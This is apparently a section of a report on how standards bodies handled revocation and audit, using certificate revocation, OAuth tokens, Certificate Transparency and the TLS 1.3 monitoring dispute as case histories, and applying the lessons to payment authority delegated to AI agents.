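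Thaler and Aboba are fairly relaxed about early flaws, provided the protocol is extensible enough for someone to fix them. SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers, fixed some of its flaws in a second version. But repairs that need many organizations to act can take decades. Bucknall and colleagues point to DNSSEC, which lets a computer verify that the address it looked up for a website is genuine. The IETF published it in 2005, and adoption is still in single digits. So MCP's hundreds of millions of downloads are weak evidence of whether its revocation works, and a weakness there may not hurt adoption until it has become hard to fix.

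### What a study of audit and revocation would measure

These studies mostly measure elapsed days, deployments and shares of influence. None of these measures shows whether a user can cancel an agent's authority or whether a bank can later prove who approved a payment. The security label in the deployment data comes closest, but it is treated as a possible cause of adoption, not as a result of the standards process. Testing how features of that process, such as written answers to objections, affect either property would require a new dataset.

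A statistical study should cover protocols that pass authority from one party to another, including failed ones and those that companies wrote alone. For each version, coders would record whether revoking authority before it expires is absent, optional or mandatory, which parties have to act on a revocation, and whether the text limits the time *W* between cancelling the authority and refusing requests that rely on it. For audit, they would record whether the protocol ties an action to the person who authorized it, who holds the record, and whether a party implicated by the record could alter or delete it. Two people should code each text independently, ideally without knowing which body produced it. The researcher would also have to test working systems, because software may omit a mandatory feature, and an optional one may be widely implemented.

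A simple comparison of the IETF with MCP's maintainers would mislead, since the two handle different problems and companies can choose the body whose rules suit them. It would be better to follow the same protocols through a change in the rules, and to find an outcome that the change should leave mostly alone, as Simcoe did with informational RFCs. MCP's compulsory tests offer one possibility, since they are likely to help revocation more than record-keeping. If *R* and *A* are the shares of revocation and audit requirements that implementations meet, the estimate would be

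(*R*<sub>after</sub> − *R*<sub>before</sub>) − (*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>)

A positive number would suggest that the tests helped, provided nothing else, such as a well-publicized theft of tokens, pushed revocation ahead at the same time.

Sample size may be the hardest problem. Suppose that 60% of specifications that went through compulsory security review make revocation mandatory, against 30% of those that did not. A study would need about 42 specifications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those 84 cases would test only one feature, such as security review, and they would have to be independent, which successive versions of OAuth or MCP are not. There may not be that many delegation protocols with public records of their development.

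## Case histories of revocation: web certificates and OAuth tokens

Web certificates and OAuth tokens have had standard revocation methods for more than a decade, long enough to show how well those methods work in practice. Certificate revocation mostly failed until browser makers rebuilt it. OAuth revocation can work well, but under its specifications, each service decides how long a revoked token stays usable.

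### How a browser finds out that a certificate is bad

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. A certificate authority, usually a company, issues it, and a browser accepts it because the browser's maker trusts that authority. Someone who steals the website's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The site's owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate before then, but notice of the revocation has to reach every browser. The IETF standardized several ways to deliver it.

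The simplest method is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which the authority publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the file and looks up the certificate it has just received. But in 2014 a browser would have had to download more than 100 MB to get the lists of every public authority, according to Netcraft, an internet security company.

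With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks one certificate at a time by sending its serial number to a server that the authority runs. The server returns a signed reply that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. This needs much less data, but the page has to wait for the reply. *CRLite*, an account of how Mozilla replaced these checks in Firefox, reports a median wait of 100 milliseconds. OCSP also reveals to the authority which website a person is about to visit. Most requests travel unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection can see this too.

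Stapling avoids both the wait and the leak. The website's own server regularly fetches a signed reply from the authority and attaches it to each new connection. The website can't forge the reply because it lacks the authority's key. But a thief running a fake copy of the site can leave the reply out, and the browser must then refuse the connection or ask the authority itself. If a certificate carries an option called Must-Staple, browsers should reject it when no reply is attached. Few site owners wanted the option. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, published by the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt, says that "a very small percentage" of the authority's subscribers asked for it.

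### Why failed checks did not protect anyone

When the authority's server did not answer, browser makers generally chose to load the page anyway, a policy known as soft fail. They did so because, if browsers refused to connect, one authority's outage would block every site that depended on it, and users would probably blame the browser.

However, soft fail defeats the purpose of the check. To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to get between the victim and the real website, for example by controlling the Wi-Fi in a café. An attacker there can also block the OCSP request, so the browser gets no answer and loads the fake site. The check therefore works only when nobody is interfering with the connection. The IETF's consensus process had supplied the mechanism, but the implementers decided what to do when it failed, and nobody forced them to choose differently.

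Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in April 2014 in a widely used encryption library, let attackers steal private keys from vulnerable servers, usually without leaving a trace in the logs. *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014) counted more than 80,000 certificates revoked in the following week and warned that the major browsers could still leave users open to impersonation attacks. Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, invited people to steal the key of a test site, and several succeeded. Cloudflare then revoked the site's certificate but left the site up. *Certificate Revocation and Heartbleed* (Sullivan, 2014) reported that Firefox refused to load it, while Internet Explorer and Safari showed a warning that users could dismiss. Chrome, which had disabled online revocation checks, loaded the site without a warning.

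A few certificates could not be effectively revoked because they contained neither a CRL nor an OCSP address. Netcraft found one on a Telecom Italia website. The authority had issued it at the end of 2011 with a three-year term, so anyone who stole the certificate's private key could have used it until the end of 2014.

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) reported a broader measurement, which used 74 scans of the internet's main address range to collect the certificates that websites presented. Authorities had revoked 8% of them, a share that surprised the researchers. Obtaining the revocation information often took browsers a lot of time and data, and mobile browsers on iOS and Android did not check at all, so many users got no benefit from the revocations. These results describe the browsers of 2015, and the arrangements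 have changed since.

### Lists that come with the browser

Browser makers got around soft fail by collecting revocations themselves and sending them to users' browsers in advance. The browser then checks each certificate on the user's own device, so an attacker on the network can't block the check and no certificate authority learns about the visit.

Chrome's version, CRLSets, contains only a selection of revocations. By Mozilla's count, recent sets took up 600 kB and held about 35,000 of four million, or about 1%. Mozilla is a competitor, but it has a good argument against selecting. Around half of revocations come without a stated reason, so a browser maker can't reliably tell a revocation for a stolen key from a routine one.

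Firefox's version, CRLite, aims to include every revocation for certificates that appear in Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. It began as a research project and, according to its site, reached Firefox's test version in January 2020. The early design used too much data for a general release, but a new compression method reduced this to about 300 kB a day, a thousandth of what downloading all the original lists daily would take. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. As CRLite replaced OCSP, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Firefox updates the data every 12 hours, so a revocation should reach an online user within roughly half a day of entering Mozilla's data.

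Let's Encrypt, meanwhile, had started publishing CRLs in 2022, and in July 2024 it announced that it would drop OCSP and rely on CRLs alone. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives the privacy leak as the main reason. The load was also considerable, peaking at 340 billion requests a month, or about 130,000 every second, according to daily.dev's summary of the announcement. Let's Encrypt removed OCSP addresses from new certificates in May 2025 and turned the service off on 6 August. Ristić (2025) suggests that this deadline may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite, since Let's Encrypt issues more certificates than any other authority.

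The IETF had standardized the CRL format long before, but implementers made this repair. They were a research team, a browser maker and a certificate authority, and each could act without waiting for a consensus. The repair is uneven. Aas (2024), in *Intent to End OCSP Service*, warned that the change might affect some software other than browsers, and Google Trust Services postponed its own OCSP shutdown to May 2026 because customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025). Most agents do not connect through a browser, so they get neither Chrome's list nor Firefox's. They depend on their software library, which may not check for revocation at all.

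### The vote for shorter lifetimes

Revocation matters less when certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Even if revocation failed completely, a thief could then use a stolen key for at most 47 days, compared with 398 before the cuts.

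The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) starts from the failures of revocation and calls relying solely on it "untenable". The Forum already required certificate authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, but they did not do so consistently. Even a prompt revocation depends on several other parties, and status checks can be slow or time out. Expiry needs nobody to act, because the browser compares the date on the certificate with its own clock.

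It also deals with certificates that were correct when issued but no longer are. The buyer of a domain name, for example, may not know that the previous owner still has a valid certificate for it. Authorities could formerly issue a certificate if they had checked within the past 398 days that the applicant controlled the domain. By 2029 the check will have to be no more than 10 days old.

Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change, none voted against it and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favor. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, since nobody could show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carried. It also feared that some website owners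 who failed to automate renewal would give up encryption. With a 47-day limit, a website needs about eight certificates a year, and renewing them by hand makes mistakes more likely.

Browser makers had most of the power over this decision, even though the vote looked like consensus. They use the Forum's requirements as a minimum standard for the authorities they trust, and an authority that major browsers reject has little to sell to public websites. In 2019 most authorities voted against a proposal to cut certificate lifetimes to about a year. Apple imposed that limit in its own products in 2020 anyway, and the industry followed. The authorities knew this when they voted in 2025, so their support doesn't show that they would have chosen 47 days themselves. The browser makers got this result because they could enforce it, and their users happen to be the people who bear the risk. Website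 owners, who have to do the extra work, had no vote as a group.

### The editor who resigned from OAuth

OAuth started outside the standards bodies, among small web companies. Its creators later took it to the IETF, where a working group wrote version 2.0. Hammer edited the specification for three years, through more than two dozen drafts, then resigned in June 2012 and removed his name from it. In a blog post the next month, he called 2.0 "a bad protocol" that failed at both security and interoperability (Hammer, 2012).

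Much of the argument was about tokens. In OAuth 1.0, a client had to sign every request and present its own credentials along with the token, so a thief who obtained only the token couldn't use it. OAuth 2.0 dropped both requirements, leaving bearer tokens protected only by the connection's encryption. Stronger protection would require further specifications.

Hammer also objected to the way OAuth 2.0 handled expiry. The group wanted to allow self-encoded tokens, which contain the user's permissions in a form that a service can check without consulting a database. This is fast, but the check can't detect that a token has been cancelled. Such tokens "cannot be revoked", Hammer wrote, and therefore have to be short-lived, so client developers must write extra code to renew them. He considered this burden greater than the benefit of dropping signatures. Thirteen years later, the certificate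 industry voted to make certificates expire much sooner, which requires renewing them more often.

He explained these choices by saying that large software vendors had outlasted everyone else. Web developers left as the work dragged on past its first year, and the remaining members wanted a framework flexible enough to fit the systems they already sold. The group could not agree on which token type to require or how clients must identify themselves, so it left such choices to implementers. The standard supports part of this complaint. In a passage that Dark Reading reprinted, it leaves client registration and the discovery of server addresses partly or fully undefined, so developers have to configure each client for each server.

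Tschofenig (2012), one of the group's chairs, replied on the IETF's mailing list that an editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with him, particularly about one security decision, and that this was not unusual. When another participant asked about corporate domination, Tschofenig answered that joining is free but takes time, so the people who stay usually have an employer with a reason to pay them. He added that Hammer had worked on OAuth for Yahoo. In a third message, Tschofenig wrote that the mailing list included both small and large companies, but that the group drew on security expertise more than it supplied it.

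These replies are a better defense of the process than of bearer tokens. Bearer tokens did have a technical defense, since developers had found OAuth 1.0's signatures hard to implement and an eavesdropper can't read a token on an encrypted connection. Without encryption, a stolen token may be one of the smaller problems. But tokens can also leak from logs, badly written apps and the services that receive them, and encrypting the connection doesn't prevent those leaks.

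Those who stayed reached this result by consensus, and implementers reinforced it. According to Hammer, Facebook was still running a draft that was a year and a half old and had no reason to update. Hammer had more influence than the bank's engineer in the earlier example would have, and he concluded that one opponent can slow a group down but can't change the outcome. Simcoe's finding that commercial participation lengthens deliberation would fit Hammer's account, though it can't show whether the group was wrong.

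Hammer predicted that OAuth 2.0 would be widely adopted, suffer major security failures and become a hated brand. Services across the web now use OAuth to protect their APIs, as he predicted. He was also at least partly right about security, because attackers have exploited well-known weaknesses in how developers implement it.

### Revoking a token and asking about one

The core OAuth 2.0 specification, published in October 2012, defined several ways to obtain a token but no standard request for revoking one. The OAuth working group usually left other functions to extensions. Ten months later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a revocation request. Because it was a separate standard, a service could follow the core specification without supporting that request.

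Under RFC 7009, a client can revoke an access token or a refresh token by sending it to a special address at the authorization server. A refresh token usually lasts longer, and the client sends it to the authorization server to get new access tokens. When the server receives a revocation request, it checks the client's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and invalidates the token. An implementation MUST support revoking refresh tokens but only SHOULD support revoking access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval.

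The difference between MUST and SHOULD reflects how services check tokens. If an access token is only a reference number, the service has to look it up with the authorization server, which can report that the token is no longer valid. If the token is self-encoded, the service checks it without contacting the authorization server, so the server would have to notify the service of a revocation through some other channel, which RFC 7009 describes as "currently non-standardized". The RFC also suggests giving access tokens short lifetimes and revoking the refresh token, so that the client can't get another access token.

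RFC 7009 was designed for users who log out or uninstall an app. It is not generally meant to counter the theft or abuse of tokens, and only the client that received a token can use it to revoke that token. This suits agents badly because, in the hotel example, the sub-agent is the client that holds the payment token, so the request would have to come from the party that may be faulty or hijacked. The user can still withdraw approval at the authorization server, perhaps on a page that lists connected apps, but each provider designs that page as it likes. The travel company is the first to know that the user has canceled, but it has no standard way to request that the sub-agent's token be revoked.

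*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines how a service that has received a token asks the authorization server about it. The service identifies itself and sends the token. The server must say whether the token is active, and it may include the scope, the expiry time, the client's identity and the name of the person who authorized it. If the token has expired or been revoked, the server replies only that it is inactive. A payment tool that kept the fuller replies would have some evidence of who had approved what, although a broad scope like "payments" would not prove that the user had agreed to this particular hotel.

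Revocation changes the authorization server's records, and introspection lets a service find out about the change. A system that supports only one of them can leave a revoked token working. Even with both, a service may cache the server's reply, and a token revoked in the meantime can keep working until the service checks again. A developer who had built a similar system raised this trade-off while reviewing the draft in December 2014. Richer agreed to discuss it in the security section and asked the reviewer to help with the text. Because the process was open, an outsider's comment led to a clear warning in the finished RFC, which leaves most of the decision to implementers and allows highly sensitive services to disable caching entirely. If a reply states when the token expires, the service MUST NOT reuse the reply after that time, but a revoked one-hour token could still work for most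 of its hour.

The OpenID Foundation, a standards organization that works mainly on login systems, has since filled part of the gap that RFC 7009 left. Its Shared Signals Framework lets one company send signed notices about security events to another. A service first registers to receive events about certain users. If one of those users changes a password or an administrator ends a session, the sender delivers a notice immediately or holds it until the service collects it. A companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the common events, including the revocation of a session. The service doesn't have to query a server before every payment, but it still decides what to do with each notice. If a notice never arrives, the service carries on as before, a problem close to soft fail.

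### What the 2025 guidance repaired

The IETF returned to OAuth's security in RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues. Lodderstedt, Bradley and Labunets posted the first draft, *OAuth Security Topics*, in November 2016. The final version came out in January 2025, after eight years and 29 revisions, according to the IETF's document history for *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (2025).

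The guidance restores some of what Hammer had wanted to keep. It recommends sender-constrained access tokens, which work only if the client proves it knows a secret key, so a thief needs more than the token. It forbids giving a user's password to the client, and discourages a method that delivered tokens through the browser's address bar, where they could easily leak. It also recommends limiting each access token to one service or a few, and to the actions the client needs. That would help the traveler who wants to cancel the hotel and keep the flight, because each booking could have its own token.

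For clients that can't keep a secret, such as phone apps, refresh tokens must now be sender-constrained or change after every use. Suppose a thief copies refresh token 1 from a phone. The app uses token 1 to get token 2, and the server marks token 1 as used. If the thief then presents token 1, the reuse indicates that two parties have had it. The server can't determine which one is legitimate, so it revokes token 2 as well, and the user has to sign in again. If the thief uses token 1 first, the app's later attempt to use it triggers the same revocation. The server can therefore revoke the tokens automatically, even if neither the user nor the app notices the theft.

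Most of these measures protect against outsiders who steal tokens. A hijacked sub-agent has its own secret key and can pass every sender check, so the user still needs prompt revocation or short token lifetimes. RFC 9700 says that authorization servers MAY revoke refresh tokens after a security event such as a password change, which leaves the decision with the operator. It also warns that following its guidance could break existing systems.

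Much of OAuth's security guidance came from implementers' experience of attacks, which the consensus process slowly turned into common rules. The IETF took over twelve years from Hammer's resignation to recommend binding tokens to their senders as best current practice, and it made the recommendation a SHOULD rather than a MUST. New attacks continue to appear, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, March 2026) extends the advice to threats found since.

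### How long a withdrawn token works, and what a shorter window costs

The longest exposure depends on a few delays. Let *d* be the time a cancellation takes to reach the authorization server, and *L* the lifetime of an access token. In the worst case the server issues a token just before it learns of the cancellation. If the payment tool checks only the expiry time, the longest possible window is

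*W*<sub>max</sub> = *d* + *L*

If the tool instead asks the authorization server and reuses each reply for a time *C*, shorter than *L*, the window is

*W*<sub>max</sub> = *d* + *C*

Asking on every call makes *C* zero. Both formulas assume that the server refuses to issue new tokens once it has processed the cancellation.

Suppose an agent works for eight hours and calls a service every six seconds, making 4,800 calls. The table leaves out *d*, which is the same in each case.

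| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Requests to the authorization server, per agent | Requests per second for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no check | 60 minutes | 8 | about 280 |
| Five-minute token, no check | 5 minutes | 96 | about 3,300 |
| One-hour token, check on every call | Almost none | 4,808 | about 167,000 |

If cancellations come at random times, the average exposure is half the maximum, or 30 minutes for the one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for the five-minute token.

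Moving from one-hour to five-minute tokens cuts the exposure by a factor of twelve and multiplies the requests by the same factor. Eliminating the last five minutes of exposure by checking the token on every call multiplies the requests by another fifty. A million such agents would then generate more traffic than Let's Encrypt's entire OCSP service did at its peak. If each check took 100 milliseconds, as OCSP did in Firefox, each agent would wait eight minutes per working day. The authorization server would also receive a record of every call, which is the privacy problem that led Let's Encrypt to give up OCSP.

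Even if its token expired after five minutes, this agent could make 50 calls first. If the payment tool applied the €400 limit to each payment rather than to the total, a hijacked agent could spend €20,000.

Checking each call with the authorization server adds little overhead when calls are rare. An agent that makes three payments a day needs three extra checks, however many web pages it reads. A sensible service could therefore check every payment, accept five-minute tokens for harmless lookups, and use shared signals to cut off a canceled agent sooner. If a signal got lost, the lookups would still end within five minutes. The payment tool would have to refuse payments whenever the authorization server did not answer, because letting them through would repeat the browsers' mistake.

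RFC 7009 leaves the choice between these arrangements to each service's risk analysis. An operator that saves money by using one-hour tokens may not have to pay for a fraudulent booking. Browser makers could shorten certificate lifetimes because public websites need browsers to accept their certificates. A card network or a large bank might do the same for payment agents by refusing tokens that last longer than five minutes.

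## Case histories of audit and visibility: Certificate Transparency, TLS 1.3 and QUIC

A card network that forced agents to use short-lived tokens would probably also want to know what the agents had paid for. Other possible auditors include the public, regulators, employers and network operators. A record that helps one of them may expose the user to another. The IETF had to choose among these auditors three times in the 2010s. It published a design that lets anybody inspect the certificates behind secure websites, and it declined to help companies decrypt recorded traffic in their own data centers. After a long dispute, it also let network operators measure the delay on a connection if both ends allow it.

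### An authority that could not rely on its own logs

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and its report *Black Tulip* (2012) found that the intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticized DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the government.

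DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com. For weeks, somebody used it to impersonate Google to users, almost all of them in Iran. The impersonation was discovered when an Iranian user saw a browser warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The Dutch government learned of the breach on 29 August, more than ten weeks after it began.

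DigiNotar's own records were little help to investigators. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates and had altered or deleted records. Those servers generally stored the logs too, so the absence of suspicious log entries proved nothing. Fox-IT listed 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because several servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's official records.

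The best evidence of the attack's scale came from OCSP status checks. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar's server, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. Investigators could estimate the number of victims because OCSP checks leak private browsing information, which later led Let's Encrypt to give up OCSP.

DigiNotar went bankrupt. The operator of a hijacked hotel sub-agent would also have to rely on logs from a compromised system.

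### How Certificate Transparency works

*Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962), by the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), describes public logs that anyone can read and that nobody, including the operator, can rewrite without leaving evidence. The logs do not depend on a certificate authority's honesty or competence. They give a domain owner a chance to find a false certificate, but do not stop an authority from issuing one.

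The usual sequence is as follows:

1. The authority sends the log a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Under the RFC, issuing a false precertificate is as serious as issuing a false certificate.
2. The log's server checks that the precertificate traces back to an authority on the log's published list. This keeps out spam and identifies whom to blame.
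3. The server returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
4. The authority puts the timestamp into the final certificate. A browser checks the log's signature on it and rejects certificates that have no valid timestamp.
5. The log adds its new entries and signs a short summary of its whole contents, called a signed tree head.

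Monitors then download every new entry. A bank could run a monitor, or pay someone to run one, to raise an alarm when a certificate the bank did not order appears under its name. Auditors check that the log's operator kept its promises. If the log works correctly, a false certificate can be in use for at most the maximum merge delay before it becomes publicly visible. In DigiNotar's case, Google could have found the false certificate by searching a log instead of waiting for a forum post.

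### A log with eight certificates

The signed summary comes from a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. A log with eight certificates has this tree:

```
                   R8
            /              \
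        H1234              H5678
       /     \            /     \
     H12     H34        H56     H78
    /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
   H1  H2  H3  H4     H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H1 is the hash of certificate 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to the root, R8. The log's operator signs R8. (The actual scheme adds a different prefix to certificates and to pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

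An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. Suppose an auditor has certificate 3 and the signed root R8. The log supplies H4, H12 and H5678, and the auditor computes

H3 = hash(certificate 3)

H34 = hash(H3, H4)

H1234 = hash(H12, H34)

R8 = hash(H1234, H5678)

If the last result matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. The auditor needed three hashes and did not have to download the other seven certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

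A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root was

R6 = hash(H1234, H56)

The log now supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor combines H1234 with H56 and checks the result against R6, then combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, combines H1234 with H5678, and checks the result against R8. If both match, the first six certificates are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced certificate 3, H1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes would match both roots.

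A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show a false certificate only to users in one country. Each tree would pass every consistency check against its own earlier versions. To catch this, browsers and auditors have to compare the signed roots they have seen, a process the RFC calls gossip. Two conflicting signed roots prove misconduct, because the operator can't deny its own signature. But the RFC left the method of comparison to a later document, so protection against split trees depended on a method not yet specified.

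Checking a log can also compromise privacy, because a browser that asks for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user visited. The RFC suggests asking through a trusted auditor or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates at once.

### Google's browser and the IETF's revision

The IETF published Certificate Transparency as an experimental RFC, not a standard. The RFC anticipated that browsers would eventually refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing [certificate authorities] to add all issued certificates to the logs". Google was in a good position to bring this about because it makes Chrome. Chrome began to require logging for all newly issued certificates in April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Browser makers later used the same power to shorten certificate lifetimes, but in the case of Certificate Transparency, one of them, Google, had also designed the mechanism.

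The IETF's own revision had no such backing. The working group planned to send it to the steering group in December 2015, according to the document history of Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2021), *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. It became RFC 9162 in December 2021, again with experimental status. It formally makes the 2013 version obsolete, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling state in its abstract.

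Log operators seem to have stayed with the 2013 version, RFC 6962. Sunlight, a log design from 2024, takes its hashes and signatures from it. In *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024), Ayer had already connected a monitor to 15 public Sunlight logs and found a problem in one of the first checks. In a mailing-list thread a year later, *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), developers exchanged code examples for RFC 6962 and a newer interface for reading logs. One participant recommended the revision, RFC 9162, for its explanation of the proofs. This indirect evidence suggests that the revision is more useful for explaining the proofs than as a protocol. Browser makers had written their rules around the first version, so certificate authorities had no reason to switch until those rules changed.

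Public logging is still part of the web's certificate system. Apple's and Chrome's policies often require timestamps from two or more logs, according to an IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates. Each timestamp adds a signature to those already in the certificates, and signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than today's. The draft would save space by building logging into the way an authority issues certificates.

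Agent payments could use the same kind of tree, but the log could not be as public. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little, whereas a public list of hotel bookings would reveal a great deal. A log could publish only a hash of each approval. The user could later prove that the approval existed and had not changed, but a bank could no longer scan the log for payments that nobody had approved. The choice of auditor therefore affects how the log is designed, as well as who can access it.

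### Banks ask to keep reading their own traffic

TLS protects private messages, and some of the companies that receive those messages asked for a way to audit them. In older versions of TLS, the client could encrypt the secret for a connection with the server's long-term public key. A bank could give a copy of the matching private key to a monitoring device, record encrypted traffic inside its data center, and decrypt it days later if something went wrong. TLS 1.3 removed this method. The two ends now agree on fresh keys for each connection and then delete them, so neither a thief who steals the server's long-term key nor the bank's monitoring device can use it to decrypt earlier traffic.

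*Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption* (Fenter, 2018) argues that some companies encrypt most of the traffic inside their own networks and need to decrypt copies of it to find faults and detect intruders, functions it calls "mission critical". At an IETF session in March 2018, supporters of such decryption added fraud monitoring and the debugging of large applications, where a fault may lie in any of many connected systems and engineers often discover it only after it has occurred.

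Even people who had worked for payment companies disagreed about the need. One engineer who had worked for several of them wrote on the IETF's mailing list that it was disingenuous to call the need to intercept one's own traffic an industry concern. A supporter answered that many companies were reluctant to speak on a public list and others did not yet know they would have a problem. Both claims could be true. Open participation favors people who follow a specification for years, and a data center manager may learn of a change only when a monitoring tool stops working.

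The proposals changed in response to objections. An early draft, which the TLS working group discussed in Prague in July 2017, would have let a server share its keys without the client's agreement. Critics wanted the client to opt in. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) then proposed an extension in which both client and server explicitly agree to let a third party read the connection.

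By early 2018 the group was also arguing over whether to discuss the subject at all. In *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018), a participant asked the chairs to give the new draft no meeting time, because the discussion in Prague had shown "a very clear lack of consensus" to work on anything of the kind. Someone replied that there had been no consensus to stop discussing it either, and that both sides had vocal supporters. Opponents answered that the IETF makes its decisions on mailing lists, and that nobody could read the enormous thread about the draft and expect rough consensus.

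The draft did get its session, in London on 19 March 2018. The IETF (2018) minutes record several objections.

- Nobody could tell the client who was listening. The party that received the keys could pass them to others, as the presenters confirmed, and a government might require operators to hand them over. One speaker thought the only remedy was to tell the client the identity of every listener, which would make the protocol more complex.
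- Researchers had formally analyzed the security of TLS 1.3 but not of this extension. Its supporters wanted to do the analysis while the group worked on the draft. Stephen Farrell, a leading opponent, thought it should come first.
- If one company owned both machines, it could arrange access privately, without a new feature in everyone's TLS.
- An attacker who broke into the monitoring system could read everything that crossed the network.

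Another participant had objected on the mailing list that the extension would also show any observer which connections had accepted monitoring. A network could then treat the others differently, for instance by blocking them.

Kathleen Moriarty, a participant, heard enough concern to block consensus and suggested limiting the extension to connections between servers inside a data center. The presenters did not think this would work because some clients, such as payment terminals in shops, are outside the data center. Their answer weakened the argument that only the company's own machines were involved. The chairs asked participants to hum for or against adopting the draft, the IETF's way of gauging support without counting votes, and found no consensus.

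The IETF's rules favored the opponents here. A working group needs rough consensus to adopt a proposal, so those who wanted no change only had to keep serious objections unresolved. Several opponents admitted that the banks had a real need, but nobody was obliged to meet it.

### Wiretapping, mass surveillance and the rival profile

The IETF had already taken two positions on who may read network traffic. RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), explains why the IETF does not consider wiretapping requirements when it designs protocols. Laws differ between countries, and a feature that gives a third party access makes a protocol more complex and therefore less secure. The RFC defines wiretapping narrowly, as delivering a message to a third party when neither the sender nor the recipient knows. A bank that decrypts messages sent to its own servers does not fit this definition, because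 the recipient knows. But a government that obtained the keys from the bank, perhaps secretly, could use them to decrypt the same messages.

RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, followed in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Farrell wrote it with Tschofenig, the OAuth chair who had answered Hammer. It commits the IETF to designing protocols that, where possible, make mass surveillance harder or more expensive. It also warns that making networks unmanageable to achieve this would be unacceptable, so each side in the TLS dispute could find support in it. Neither RFC decided the matter alone, but because of the two together, the banks had to explain how their feature would avoid helping other listeners. They were unable to do so in London.

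The companies found another standards body in ETSI, a European organization that writes many telecommunications standards. In late 2018, a few months after TLS 1.3 came out, ETSI published a rival profile in which the server reuses one key for many connections and gives a copy to the monitoring devices. ETSI first called it eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in 2019 after the IETF objected to the use of the TLS name.

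Ordinary TLS 1.3 clients can connect to such a server without any change, so the server doesn't need their agreement, which the extension that the IETF declined would have required. The IETF's refusal kept a listening feature out of the protocol that everyone uses, but it could not stop a company from sharing keys on its own servers. Clients of that company may have lost a notice that the extension would have given them. For everyone else, the refusal seems to have been safer, since browsers never had to support the extension and a government could not demand that they accept it.

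MCP and A2A normally run over TLS, so this decision applies to them too. A network operator between the hotel sub-agent and the payment tool sees only encrypted traffic, and a bank can't reconstruct the user's approval by recording that traffic. Evidence has to come from a party in the delegation chain. The 2026 proposals for agent audit records start from the same constraint.

### QUIC's passage from Google to the IETF

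Google had already deployed QUIC when it offered the protocol to the IETF. QUIC carries web traffic in place of the older TCP, which handles delivery, and TLS, which handles encryption. It sets up connections faster, and a lost packet from one file need not hold up the others. *QUIC* (Hamilton, Iyengar and colleagues, 2016) described the version then in use, which was optimized for HTTP/2, the current version of HTTP at the time. In a more general draft, Hamilton and colleagues explained that QUIC encrypts most of its headers, the labels on each packet. Network equipment can't read or alter the encrypted headers, so companies can later change the protocol without waiting for every operator to update its equipment.

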